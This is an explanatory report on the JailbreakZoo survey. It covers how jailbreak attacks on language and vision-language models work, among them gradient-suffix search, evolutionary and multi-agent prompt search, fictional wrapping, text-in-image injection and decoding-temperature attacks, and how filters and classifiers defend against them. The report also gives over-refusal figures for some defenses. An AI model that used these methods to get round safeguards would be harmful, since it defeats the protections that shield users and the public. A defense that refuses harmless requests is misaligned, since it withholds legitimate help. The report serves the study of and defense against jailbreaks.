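# JailbreakZoo: a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses for language and vision-language models

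## What JailbreakZoo is and what it means by a jailbreak

*JailbreakZoo* (2024), by Haibo Jin, Haohan Wang and five co-authors, surveys the ways people get AI models to produce output that their developers trained them to refuse, and the defenses against those methods. It covers large language models (LLMs), which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text. Among VLMs, the survey concentrates on those that answer in text. A companion web page with the same name lists papers on the subject.

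An LLM that has only learned to predict text will continue almost anything, including a request for dangerous instructions. Developers therefore add safety training, which makes the model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input or setting chosen to make a safety-trained model produce output it would normally refuse. The word comes from mobile phones, where jailbreaking meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions on what the owner could install. *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods* (University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, 2025), a news article about Wang and Jin's work, uses the term the same way, for techniques that get around a model's safety guardrails so that it answers a harmful query.

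### Authors, versions and venue

The survey's seven authors, Jin, Wang, Leyang Hu, Xinnuo Li, Peiyan Zhang, Chonghan Chen and Jun Zhuang, come from six universities. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign led the work. Wang is an assistant professor of information sciences there and Jin is a doctoral student, though Jin's homepage lists Jin as a visiting scholar in Wang's lab until June 2024, the month the first version of the survey appeared. Jin and Wang also develop attacks. In 2024 they published a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, on using cipher characters to get past the moderation filters around LLMs.

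JailbreakZoo first appeared in June 2024 on arXiv, which hosts papers without requiring peer review. Further versions followed in July 2024 and November 2025. arXiv delivers the same text for both of these later versions, so the 2025 date does not mean that the survey covers work from 2025.

*JailbreakZoo* (2024) seems never to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. Its record in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists only the preprint, but that record dates from August 2024, which is too early to settle the matter. The publication list on first author Haibo Jin's page at the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences is stronger evidence. As of April 2026, it included conference papers from 2024 and 2025 but not the survey. This isn't proof, but it would be odd for a first author to leave out a published version.

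### How the authors compiled it

JailbreakZoo is a narrative review. Jin and colleagues read papers, sorted the attacks into seven types and the defenses into a separate set of types, and described examples of each. They ran no experiments, so any success rate in the survey comes from other researchers' tests, on models and requests those researchers chose.

JailbreakZoo also gives no search method and no rule for choosing its 159 references. A systematic review would name the databases searched, the search terms and the grounds for leaving a paper out, so that another team could repeat the search. If an attack or defense is missing from JailbreakZoo, readers can't tell whether the authors rejected it or never saw it. The number of papers under a heading doesn't show how common that kind of attack is in the research, let alone among people who misuse models.

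The newest arXiv papers that JailbreakZoo cites date from May 2024, about a month before its first version appeared, so the survey describes the field as it stood in spring 2024.

At least one reference is wrong. *JailbreakZoo* cites a cell biology paper (its reference 9) for the idea of jailbreaking as a software concept. The mistake affects a sentence of background and none of the categories, but it is a reason to open a cited paper before relying on what *JailbreakZoo* attributes to it, particularly since there is no sign that a journal's referees checked the list.

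### The companion list, and why some people call it a dataset

The JailbreakZoo list is older than the survey. Jin announced it in March 2024 as "a dedicated repository" on the jailbreaking of large models, and announced a website of the same name in June. A footnote in the survey links to the repository, on the code-hosting site GitHub, for "related papers", so the survey presents it as a reading list.

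In January 2025, TIB, the German national library of science and technology, created a catalogue entry, *JailbreakZoo* (2025), that describes JailbreakZoo as a dataset of jailbreak prompts and responses for LLMs and VLMs. The entry cites the survey as the place where the dataset is defined, but the survey contains no such collection.

JailbreakZoo is a survey and provides neither a benchmark nor a dataset. Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) classify it this way in a table of earlier work in *SoK*, a review that also tests attacks and defenses. However, their introduction names it among the benchmarks that have helped researchers reproduce and compare results.

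The name may have contributed to the confusion, since machine-learning researchers often call a downloadable collection of models a "model zoo". The JailbreakZoo paper provides neither a dataset nor a benchmark. A dataset would supply prompts to run or to train a filter on. For example, the jailbreak portion of one released by Hong and colleagues contains 445,752 pairs of system and user prompts, each labeled with its source and tactic. A benchmark would add a fixed set of harmful requests and a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that different teams could compare scores. Because the paper has neither, a claim that someone "evaluated a model on JailbreakZoo" would need further explanation.

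### Safety training, and a misleading name for it

Jin and colleagues call safety training "ethical alignment". One form of it, which they call "prompt-tuning alignment", is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on examples that come with the desired answer. The procedure in equations 1 and 2 of *JailbreakZoo* updates all the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The name is likely to mislead readers who know the field, because in most of the literature prompt tuning leaves the weights unchanged and learns a small set of extra inputs to place in front of the user's text.

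In outline, the developer collects prompts and writes, or has people write, a good answer to each, which for a harmful prompt is a refusal. For each token of that answer, the training program computes the model's probability for that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. After many thousands of steps, the model tends to refuse requests that resemble the harmful examples. The probability of a harmful answer to such a request falls, but usually not to zero, and it may fall much less for requests phrased in ways the examples did not include.

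### The formula for a jailbreak

The survey formally defines a jailbreak using the same quantity as in training. During training, the developer changes the model's weights while keeping the prompts fixed. The attacker changes the prompt instead and leaves the weights as they are.

Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, … yₘ for the tokens of some harmful output. In notation a little simpler than the paper's, the probability that the model produces this output is a product:

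p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the input and all the output tokens before it. The attacker looks for the input x that makes the product as large as possible. For a VLM, x can include an image, so the attacker can vary pixels as well as words.

Suppose a harmful output has three tokens, and that after a plainly worded request the model gives the first a probability of 0.1, the second 0.5 given the first, and the third 0.8 given the first two. The probability of the whole output is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the model would produce it about once in 25 attempts. If another input raises the first probability to 0.6 and leaves the other two unchanged, the product becomes 0.24, and the attacker prefers that input. All of the gain comes from the first token, which the model was unlikely to produce after the plain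 request.

Equations 7 and 10 have this backwards. They use "arg min", the input for which a quantity is smallest, although the paper's text describes maximizing. Equations 8 and 11 are correct. Taken literally, equations 7 and 10 would have the attacker choose a probability of 0.04 over 0.24 and search for the input least likely to produce anything harmful. The mistake may have arisen because programs for this kind of search usually minimize the negative logarithm of the probability, which is equivalent to maximizing the probability. The negative natural logarithm is about 3.22 for 0.04 and 1.43 for 0.24, so minimizing it correctly selects 0.24, but equations 7 and 10 leave out the logarithm.

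Even with the sign corrected, the formula describes the attacker's goal but doesn't define success. Some input always gives the highest probability, even when the model is so well defended that this probability is negligible. Calling that input a jailbreak requires setting a probability threshold or checking the model's output.

The formula also concerns one exact output, but a harmful request usually has many acceptable answers in different wordings, and an attacker cares about their total probability. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, even when the model may well be complying. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to less than one in a billion. If the search covered every possible input, a good solution would be to paste in the harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which would teach the attacker nothing. Researchers who use this kind of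 objective therefore have to fix the request first and search among the ways of presenting it.

The mathematics doesn't refer to harm either. The product works equally well for a soup recipe, so someone has to decide beforehand that y is an output the model should refuse. Hong and colleagues instead define a jailbreak prompt as an input crafted to make an LLM violate its guardrails or its instruction hierarchy, meaning the order of priority among the instructions it receives. Under that definition, tricking a model into ignoring its operator's harmless instruction to discuss only cooking would count as a jailbreak. Under the definition at the start of this section, it would count only if the model would normally have refused, and under the survey's formula, it would depend on whether anyone labels the output harmful.

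Some ways of getting harmful output do not fit the formula because they leave the input unchanged. Someone with a copy of the model can fine-tune it to stop refusing, or change the settings that control how the program picks each token from the probabilities. The phrase "input or setting" in the wider definition covers changes to these settings, but whether to call fine-tuning a jailbreak is partly a matter of taste.

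### What the attacker can see

How an attacker might pursue the maximum depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output probabilities. The attacker can then calculate the product in the formula and work out which changes to the input are likely to raise it. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, so they have to try an input, read the answer and adjust.

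Hong and colleagues add a gray-box setting between the white-box and black-box settings, in which the attacker gets some extra information, such as confidence scores or the logarithms of token probabilities. In the example above, a white-box attacker knows the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 and how to change them, a gray-box attacker might see the values but not the gradients, and a black-box attacker sees only a refusal.

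White-box attacks have some relevance even to the many commercial models whose weights are secret, because an input built on one model sometimes succeeds on another. This is called transfer. An attacker can compute an input using a model with public weights, then try it on a model with secret weights. The success rate has to be measured, and it differs between methods and between pairs of models.

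### What a success rate measures

Researchers mostly compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. The judge of which answers count may be a person, a simple rule or another model, and the choice can change the rate a lot. For example, a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases will count a rambling, useless reply as a success, while a person who knows the subject would not.

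The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. The plainly worded request above, with its probability of 0.04, produces the harmful output 4% of the time when a researcher samples one answer. If the researcher draws ten independent samples from the same model with the same prompt, and records a success if any of them contains the harmful output, the rate is about 34%. With a hundred samples, it is about 98%.

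So a bare percentage is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues complain that papers report raw jailbreak rates, likelihoods of compliance, scores for policy violation and loosely defined "toxicity", which readers cannot convert into one another. They also cite studies reporting success rates above 90% on GPT-4, Claude 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Those figures are good evidence that safety training left large gaps in those models, but much weaker evidence that one attack is better than another, unless the same judge scored both on the same requests with the same number of tries. *JailbreakZoo* gathers its numbers from separate papers, so it cannot supply that comparison.

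## The attack categories and the cases that test them

*JailbreakZoo* sorts attacks on LLMs into five categories and attacks on VLMs into three. The category names don't all describe the same aspect of an attack. For example, "gradient-based" refers to the information an attacker uses, and "multi-agent-based" to the number of models involved. The table below describes all eight categories in the same terms. The target is the model the attacker wants a harmful answer from.

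| Category | What the attacker varies | What guides the choice | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (LLM) | Tokens in the prompt | The target's gradients | White-box |
| Evolutionary-based (LLM) | A pool of candidate prompts | A score for each candidate | Black-box or gray-box, depending on the score |
| Demonstration-based (LLM) | Fixed text placed around the request | Nothing, once someone has written the text | Black-box |
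| Rule-based (LLM) | The form of the request | A transformation chosen in advance | Black-box |
| Multi-agent-based (LLM) | The wording of the prompt | Feedback from other models | Black-box |
| Prompt-to-image injection (VLM) | Whether the request arrives as text or inside an image | A transformation chosen in advance | Black-box |
| Prompt-image perturbation (VLM) | Pixels, sometimes together with words | Usually gradients | Usually white-box |
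| Proxy model transfer (VLM) | Usually pixels | The gradients of a different model | Black-box |

### The five categories for LLMs

Gradient-based attacks need the most access to the model. The best known is GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the model's gradients to choose a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. In the previous section's three-token example, this would mean raising the first probability from 0.1 to 0.6.

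In an evolutionary-based attack, the attacker keeps a pool of candidate prompts, makes altered copies, scores them and discards the weak ones. GPTFuzzer starts from human-written prompts and scores candidates using the target's answers. AutoDAN, by Liu and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm to produce prompts that look less suspicious. It needs different access to the target because, as Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues note in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), it uses the probability of a chosen output, which a service that returns only text doesn't reveal.

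In a demonstration-based attack, the attacker inserts a request into a fixed prompt. DeepInception, for example, wraps the request in layers of fiction. The category's name is a little confusing because a "demonstration" in machine learning is usually a worked example for the model to imitate, and a fixed prompt need not contain one.

A rule-based attack changes the form of a request using a transformation the attacker chose beforehand. CodeChameleon turns requests into programming tasks, and ReNeLLM rewords them and places them inside an ordinary-looking exercise. Multi-agent-based attacks divide the work between models. In PAIR, one model proposes prompts, another evaluates the results, and the first uses that feedback to try again.

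### The three categories for VLMs

Prompt-to-image injection puts the harmful request in an image instead of the text prompt. FigStep does this by displaying the request as written words. A model whose safety training was mostly text may answer a request shown in an image that it would refuse as text.

Prompt-image perturbation changes an image slightly, and sometimes the accompanying text as well, to push the model toward a harmful answer. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, describes one such attack. Proxy model transfer uses the transfer method described in the previous section, usually with images. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues built images using public image-and-text models and then tested them on several VLMs.

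That makes eight categories, but *JailbreakZoo* reports seven types of jailbreak in its abstract and introduction and doesn't explain the difference. The cause may be a naming error. The main text and one figure use the first VLM category's name for the second as well, so a count of distinct names there would give two VLM categories instead of three, and seven in all. Jin and colleagues could just as well have split a category late and forgotten to update the total.

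### Attacks that fit several categories

The miscount is easy to fix, but the overlap between the categories is harder because each of the five LLM categories is based on a different kind of feature. In order, these are a search signal, a search algorithm, a fixed wording, a transformation and the presence of several models. An attack has all of these features to some degree, so it can belong in more than one category.

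GPTFuzzer has features of three categories. It starts from fixed prompts written by people, like a demonstration-based attack, and alters and selects them over many rounds, like an evolutionary one. It also uses one language model to alter the prompts and another model to judge the answers, which suggests a multi-agent attack. "Evolutionary" is probably the best label, but only if the search algorithm matters more than the other features, and the category names don't imply that it does. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) avoids this problem by treating how someone finds a prompt separately from what the prompt does to the model.

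Some of the survey's placements are harder to defend. For example, it classifies a 2023 attack by Huang and colleagues as evolutionary, although the attack leaves the prompt alone and changes the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token.

Changing the decoding settings can make a model much more likely to start a harmful answer. Suppose a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.9 and the first token of a harmful answer 0.1. Raising the temperature, a common setting, makes the choice between them more random. Doubling it from 1 to 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The square roots are about 0.95 and 0.32, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, so the harmful opening is now two and a half times as likely.

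The attack fits none of the five categories well, because they all concern the prompt. *JailbreakZoo* puts it with the evolutionary attacks, perhaps because the attacker has to search among settings, but that search doesn't involve a pool of prompts, altered copies or selection over generations. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) has a separate parameter-based category for it.

*JailbreakZoo* lists the attack by Hayase and colleagues as multi-agent, but they contrast it in a footnote with methods in which a language model refines the candidate prompts. Their attack searches for a harmful prompt by querying the target model and measuring how close each candidate comes to producing a chosen output.

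"Evolutionary" would have been a closer label for the attack by Hayase and colleagues, because their method keeps a pool of candidates, changes them at random and retains the best. The survey's choice has some merit, since the main version of the attack uses a second model, which the attacker runs locally to shortlist candidates before paying for queries to the target. But this model only supplies probabilities. It doesn't write prompts or comment on them, as the models in PAIR do, and Hayase and colleagues also built a version without it.

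The misplacement also means that the category combines attacks that used different levels of access to the target. PAIR needs only the target's answers, while Hayase and colleagues used token-probability information from OpenAI's service, which Hong and colleagues call gray-box access. A reader who concluded from PAIR that multi-agent attacks work against any service that returns text would be wrong about Hayase and colleagues' attack.

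TASTLE has the opposite problem. The survey places it among the evolutionary attacks, although it works much like PAIR, with one model writing candidate prompts and another judging the answers. Improving prompts over several rounds isn't enough to justify this placement, because PAIR does that too and the survey puts it in a different category.

The survey correctly lists AutoDAN under two categories, because two unrelated methods share the name, although the double listing looks like a mistake at first. The AutoDAN by Liu and colleagues is under evolutionary attacks, and the one by Zhu and colleagues is under gradient-based attacks. Anyone looking up a result for "AutoDAN" needs to check the authors.

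GCG, Liu's AutoDAN and the attack by Hayase and colleagues all try to raise the probability of a chosen output, which is the quantity in the survey's formal definition of a jailbreak. They differ in how they search for a prompt that does this. *JailbreakZoo* puts them in separate categories (gradient-based, evolutionary-based and multi-agent-based), so a reader who goes through it heading by heading may not notice that they share a goal.

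### What the LLM categories are good for

The categories are still useful because they group papers by techniques a newcomer can recognize. Someone who has just read about a genetic algorithm for writing jailbreaks can find similar work under the evolutionary heading without first working out what access the attack needs or why it succeeds. A few misplaced papers don't make that search much harder.

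The categories can also help researchers choose a varied sample of attacks. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same five categories to study what happens inside a model during a jailbreak. It tests seven methods, one or two from each category, on five models from the Llama and Vicuna families. Earlier studies of this kind had mostly looked at a few classic attacks, such as GCG and PAIR.

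He and colleagues first trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether the prompt is harmful or safe. The training data paired harmful requests with harmless versions that GPT-4 had written, such as a question about protecting personal information in place of one about stealing it. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the probes were right about 99% of the time from around the tenth layer onward. (A model processes its input in a series of layers.)

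He and colleagues then ran the probes on jailbreak prompts. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most of the prompts as safe, whatever their category. They take this as a sign that the categories share a core mechanism, in which a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. This early-layer result is weaker than it sounds, because the probes reached their high accuracy only around the tenth layer.

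The survey's categories line up with a measurable difference in the later layers of Llama 2. In the final layers, the probes still classified prompts from ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception, the rule-based and demonstration-based methods, as safe. They classified prompts from AutoDAN and PAIR as harmful, even though those methods can also get harmful answers.

The results divide the five categories into only two groups. Methods that use a set wording or transformation hide the harmful intent well, and methods that search for a prompt hide it less well. With one or two methods per category, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the categories or the particular methods. He and colleagues also translated the model's internal activity into words and found that for some rule-based prompts, as for PAIR's, refusal words such as "Sorry" remained likely through to the last layer. This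 variation within a category is a reason not to rely too heavily on the averages.

### Where perturbation and transfer overlap

For VLMs, the overlap is mostly between the perturbation and transfer categories. "Perturbation" describes what the attacker alters, while "transfer" describes how the attacker gets around a lack of access. An attacker who computes a small change to an image on a public model and then shows the image to a commercial one has done both, as in the attack by Zhao and colleagues. Separating the categories would require excluding every attack that is later transferred from "perturbation", and then a paper that tests the same image on two models would belong to one category for the first test and the other for the second.

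*JailbreakZoo* has no separate transfer category for attacks on LLMs. It classifies GCG as a gradient-based attack, even though Zou and colleagues built GCG prompts on Vicuna, an open model, and used them on commercial models. According to Hayase and colleagues, the attack success rate was 46% on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's Bard, but only 2% on Claude. The same attack would count as proxy model transfer if it used a pattern of pixels instead of a string of tokens.

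The figures give a reason to track how well attacks transfer between models. A method that works on nearly half of the test requests with one commercial model and almost none with another poses a very different threat to the two companies. It would be simpler to record transfer as a property of each attack, alongside the kind of input it alters, for both LLMs and VLMs.

### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

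At least four of the works that *JailbreakZoo* lists among its VLM attacks target vision-language pre-training models. These models learn from large numbers of captioned images, and many are used for tasks such as finding the caption that best matches a picture. An attack might slightly change a photograph of a dog so that the model matches it with a caption about a bus.

An input that makes a caption-matching model choose the wrong caption is an adversarial example, which Hayase and colleagues define as an input designed by an adversary to make a machine-learning model misbehave. It doesn't seem to be a jailbreak, because the model has no safety training and so no refusals to get around, and the wrong caption isn't harmful in itself. Context Awesome's *awesome-lvlm-attack*, a list of papers on attacks against large VLMs, has separate headings for adversarial attacks and jailbreaks.

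The best argument for including these papers is that many VLMs that do refuse requests contain a pre-training model that processes images, so a method for misleading that model may be a step toward jailbreaking the whole system. That would justify discussing the papers as background. To count such a method as a jailbreak, though, a researcher would have to show that the complete VLM refuses a request when it comes with the original image and answers it when it comes with the altered one.

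Most of the attacks in the survey are both jailbreaks and adversarial examples, but an attack can be one without the other. The altered photograph is an adversarial example but not a jailbreak. The decoding attack by Huang and colleagues is a jailbreak under this report's definition, but it is not an adversarial example because its input is an ordinary request.

Hayase and colleagues provide two borderline cases. In one, they evaded OpenAI's moderation classifier, which labels text as harmful or acceptable, nearly 100% of the time. The classifier doesn't answer requests, so fooling it produces no harmful output. Doing so may remove one of a system's several safeguards, but whether a jailbreak follows depends on how the model behind the classifier responds.

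Their main experiments tried to make a model produce an exact harmful string, a narrower goal than the compliance most jailbreaks seek. This is much harder for methods designed for ordinary jailbreaks. When they adapted Liu's AutoDAN to the task on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, one of its two versions succeeded on one of 574 strings and the other on none. Their own method succeeded on 79% in the most favorable setting, and on 39% with a different-sized Vicuna model as the local helper.

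Making a model produce an exact string isn't always useful. In the tests on a version of GPT-3.5, the model produced 161 of the 574 strings immediately because it tended to continue repeated text already in its input. This is the copying shortcut from the previous section, though it could matter in a system where another program will run the string as a command. The survey's formal definition fits this experiment better than it fits most of the attacks the survey covers.

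### How far the parallels between LLMs and VLMs go

The abstract of *JailbreakZoo* calls for "a unified perspective" on jailbreaks and defenses. Covering text and image attacks in one survey is a reasonable start, and Jin and colleagues also draw parallels between the two sets of categories. One parallel, between proxy model transfer and rule-based attacks on LLMs, is weak.

Neither rule-based nor proxy-based attacks require the target's weights, but the same is true of demonstration-based and multi-agent-based attacks, so this doesn't make rule-based attacks the right comparison. A rule-based attacker applies a transformation chosen in advance, and could do so by hand. A proxy-based attacker has to search for the right input using another model's gradients, then hope that the target shares that model's weaknesses. The defenses would differ too. Training the target to recognize code or reworded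 requests might help against rule-based attacks, but would do nothing against a pattern of pixels.

A GCG prompt built on Vicuna and used on GPT-4 is a much closer match for proxy model transfer. Prompt-to-image injection is a good counterpart to rule-based attacks. Turning a request into an image of its text is a fixed transformation, like turning it into a programming task, and in both cases the attacker hopes safety training didn't cover the new form. Gradient-guided image perturbations correspond to gradient-based attacks on text.

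Some LLM categories have no counterpart among the three VLM categories. For example, an attacker could use one model to propose combinations of text and images and another to judge the answers, as PAIR does with text alone. That attack would not clearly fit any of the VLM categories unless it also used one of their techniques.

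## The defense categories and the evidence on them

*JailbreakZoo* sorts defenses for LLMs into six categories and defenses for VLMs into three. The LLM categories are easier to use than the attack categories because five of them correspond to stages in handling a request: checking the prompt, altering it, adding instructions to it, intervening while the model writes, and checking the finished answer. The sixth is fine-tuning, which a developer does before any request arrives.

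### The six categories for LLMs

A **prompt detection** defense rejects suspicious prompts and passes the rest to the model unchanged. The earliest ones measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. For a prompt of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. The strings that GCG adds to a request are mostly gibberish, so their tokens are much less likely. Adding 20 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each to a 20-token prompt with a perplexity of 10 raises the perplexity to about 316, and a filter with a threshold of 100 would reject the prompt. Adding the same string to a 180-token prompt with the same initial perplexity raises it to only about 20. This is a good reason for a filter to also consider length, as a classifier by Alon and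 Kamfonas does.

A perplexity filter does little to stop jailbreaks written in ordinary prose. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) tested one on Vicuna with a fixed set of 100 harmful requests. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3%, but PAIR's stayed at 69% and a popular handwritten prompt's at 90%.

**Prompt perturbation** changes the prompt to try to break the jailbreak. The defense may paraphrase the text, split it into different tokens or change random characters.

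**Demonstration-based** defenses add safety instructions. A self-reminder, for example, surrounds the user's message with text that tells the model to answer responsibly. As with the attack category of the same name, many of these defenses contain no demonstration, so "safety prompts" would be a clearer name.

**Generation intervention** changes how the model writes its answer. In RAIN, the model produces a few tokens tentatively and then evaluates whether they are safe. If they are, it keeps them and continues. Otherwise it rewinds to where those tokens began and tries others. (*JailbreakZoo* calls the authors "Rain et al." in one place and credits a diagram of the method to a different paper in another. The authors are Li and colleagues.)

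This checking takes time. *LLM Self Defense* (Helbling et al., 2023) mentions a 300% increase in generation time for a defense of this kind, so an answer takes four times as long. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu et al., 2024) left RAIN out of its tests because RAIN was so slow.

**Response evaluation** judges the model's answer after it is generated. Helbling and colleagues use a language model to check whether the answer is harmful. In Bergeron, a second model also helps the first rewrite an unsafe answer. This check can work even when the prompt disguises the request, as long as the answer is recognizably harmful.

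**Model fine-tuning** changes the model's weights. One method, goal prioritization, trains the model on harmful and harmless requests with instructions to put either safety or helpfulness first. When the model is in use, the developer always adds the instruction to put safety first. The method therefore needs both training and a safety prompt, and the survey discusses it under both headings.

### When a vote among altered prompts helps

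SmoothLLM, the best-known perturbation defense, makes several altered copies of a prompt, gets an answer to each and follows the majority. Suppose it makes five copies, and each one jailbreaks the model independently with probability 0.3. The majority is jailbroken if three, four or five copies succeed:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

The vote roughly halves the attacker's chance of success. But if the attack succeeds on each copy with probability 0.7, the same calculation gives about 0.84, and the defender would do better to answer a single altered copy. The vote helps only when the alterations have already brought the attack's chance of success on each copy below one half.

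Assuming independence is probably optimistic, since all five copies come from the same prompt. If they always succeeded or failed together, the vote would leave the attacker's chance of success at 0.3.

Chao and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt, changing 10% of the characters in each copy. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 80% to 4%, but the handwritten prompt's fell only from 90% to 73%. We'd expect this if a GCG string depends on its exact characters while a handwritten prompt still makes sense with some typos.

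### The three categories for VLMs

The survey divides VLM defenses into fine-tuning, response evaluation and prompt perturbation. All three names also appear in its list of LLM defenses, whereas its LLM and VLM attack lists have no category names in common. The survey's "unified perspective" therefore works better for defenses than for attacks.

The methods also carry over fairly well. DRESS fine-tunes a VLM using written feedback from a language model. ECSO has the VLM check its own answers for unsafe content, and converts a suspicious image into a text description so that the underlying language model's safety training can take effect. JailGuard alters the text or image in a query, using 19 kinds of alteration, and flags the query as an attack if the resulting answers differ too much.

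SmoothLLM and JailGuard are in the same category, and both make altered copies of the input. SmoothLLM uses the copies to choose an answer, while JailGuard uses them to decide whether to flag an attack.

### Defenses that cross the categories

Jin and colleagues classify AdaShield as a fine-tuning defense, although they write in the same passage that it requires no fine-tuning of the VLM. AdaShield searches for good safety instructions and adds them to the input. It would be a demonstration-based defense under their LLM categories, but their VLM categories don't include that type, which may explain the misclassification.

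JailbreakZoo lists MLLM-Protector under both fine-tuning and response evaluation. The method uses one component to detect harmful answers and another to rewrite them. Both act after the VLM has answered, so response evaluation is the better category. The survey also calls the method "post-hoc filtering" while discussing it as fine-tuning.

Gradient Cuff is harder to classify. It slightly changes a prompt's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model) and estimates how sharply the model's tendency to accept the request changes. The change tends to be larger for jailbreak prompts, so the method uses it to detect them. The survey lists Gradient Cuff under perturbation, which describes its technique, but a developer deciding where to put it in a system would care more about its purpose, which is detection.

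*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a later defense by the AI company Anthropic that covers several stages. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible content. When a new threat appears, the company can revise the definitions and generate new examples.

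In the survey's terms, the first classifier is a form of prompt detection. The second is closest to response evaluation, but it also somewhat resembles generation intervention because it can assess an answer before it is complete.

Anthropic's successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), fits the six categories less well. Its "exchange classifiers" judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an attacker may get the model to write something that looks harmless out of context. The system also uses probes on the model's internal activity, the technique that He and colleagues used to study jailbreaks. These probes have no obvious place in the six categories.

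Anthropic's new system runs its more compute-intensive classifier only on content that an earlier, lighter check has flagged. If the classifier uses 20 times as much compute as the lighter check, and the lighter check flags 5% of exchanges, the system uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units of compute per exchange, instead of 20 for running the classifier every time. Anthropic concludes that the system is robust and efficient enough for commercial use, but it is assessing its own product.

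### The early tests

Jin and colleagues call evaluations of LLM defenses "relatively scarce" and cite two. The larger, by Xu and colleagues, covers nine attacks and seven defenses on Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the survey gives the number of defenses as five.

Xu and colleagues first ran the attacks on 60 harmful requests without any defense. They then tested the successful prompts against each defense and counted how many got past it. They also tried 805 harmless prompts to see how many each defense would block by mistake.

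Bergeron did best. Averaged over the attacks, it let through 11% of the jailbreak prompts on Llama 2, 17% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29% on Vicuna, and it accepted at least 98% of the harmless prompts. The Llama 2 figure is slightly too low because it counts DeepInception as 0%, although no DeepInception prompt had worked on that model in the first place. Without DeepInception, the average is about 12%.

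OpenAI's moderation service let through 82% to 93% of attacks. A tool called Aegis stopped nearly every attack, but it also blocked all 805 harmless prompts on Llama 2 and all but six on Vicuna. Rejecting every prompt would have worked about as well, so a defense's attack success rate means little without its false alarm rate.

A defense can accept a harmless prompt and still produce a poor answer. Xu and colleagues scored the answers from three of the defenses and called the differences minor, but on Vicuna the scores were 4.78 for Bergeron, 2.24 for SmoothLLM and 0.75 for RA-LLM, which drops random parts of the prompt.

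The second evaluation, by Varshney and colleagues, compared simple ways of changing the prompt. According to *JailbreakZoo*, they found that safety instructions and worked examples strongly affected both safety and "over-defensiveness", the refusal of harmless requests. Having the model check itself made it much more over-defensive.

Such evaluations are no longer scarce. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites several, including one with 19 attacks and nine defenses and another with nine attacks and nine defenses. No defense was best in every case in either evaluation.

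### Sixteen defenses on one model

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, ran 13 attacks against 16 defenses on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, which they chose because its safety training is weak. They used 50 harmful requests and had another model, Llama Guard 3, judge the answers. They measured over-refusal with the XSTest collection of prompts. The table gives results for ten of the defenses, grouped by the survey's categories.

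| Defense | Category | Average attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Perplexity filter | Prompt detection | 35.1% | 5.2% |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt detection | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| SmoothLLM | Prompt perturbation | 43.5% | 22.0% |
| RA-LLM | Prompt perturbation | 11.8% | 93.2% |
| Self-reminder | Demonstration | 21.3% | 17.6% |
| Goal prioritization | Demonstration | 10.2% | 17.6% |
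| SafeDecoding | Generation intervention | 31.3% | 14.0% |
| Self-evaluation | Response evaluation | 12.9% | 29.2% |
| Safety tuning | Model fine-tuning | 56.8% | 6.4% |
| Safe Unlearning | Model fine-tuning | 14.8% | 20.0% |

A defense's category is a poor guide to how well it works. Safety tuning and Safe Unlearning both change the model's weights, but safety tuning barely helped, while Safe Unlearning cut the average attack success rate by three quarters. The differences among prompt detection defenses, and among prompt perturbation defenses, are about as large.

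Prompt Guard, a small classifier that reads the prompt, had the best test results, stopping every attack without causing extra refusals. This shows only that it recognizes these 13 kinds of attack. An attacker who knows about a classifier can search for prompts that get past it, as Hayase and colleagues did with OpenAI's moderation classifier. For the same reason, Chao and colleagues, who tested defenses with prompts built against undefended models, call their success rates a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the defense.

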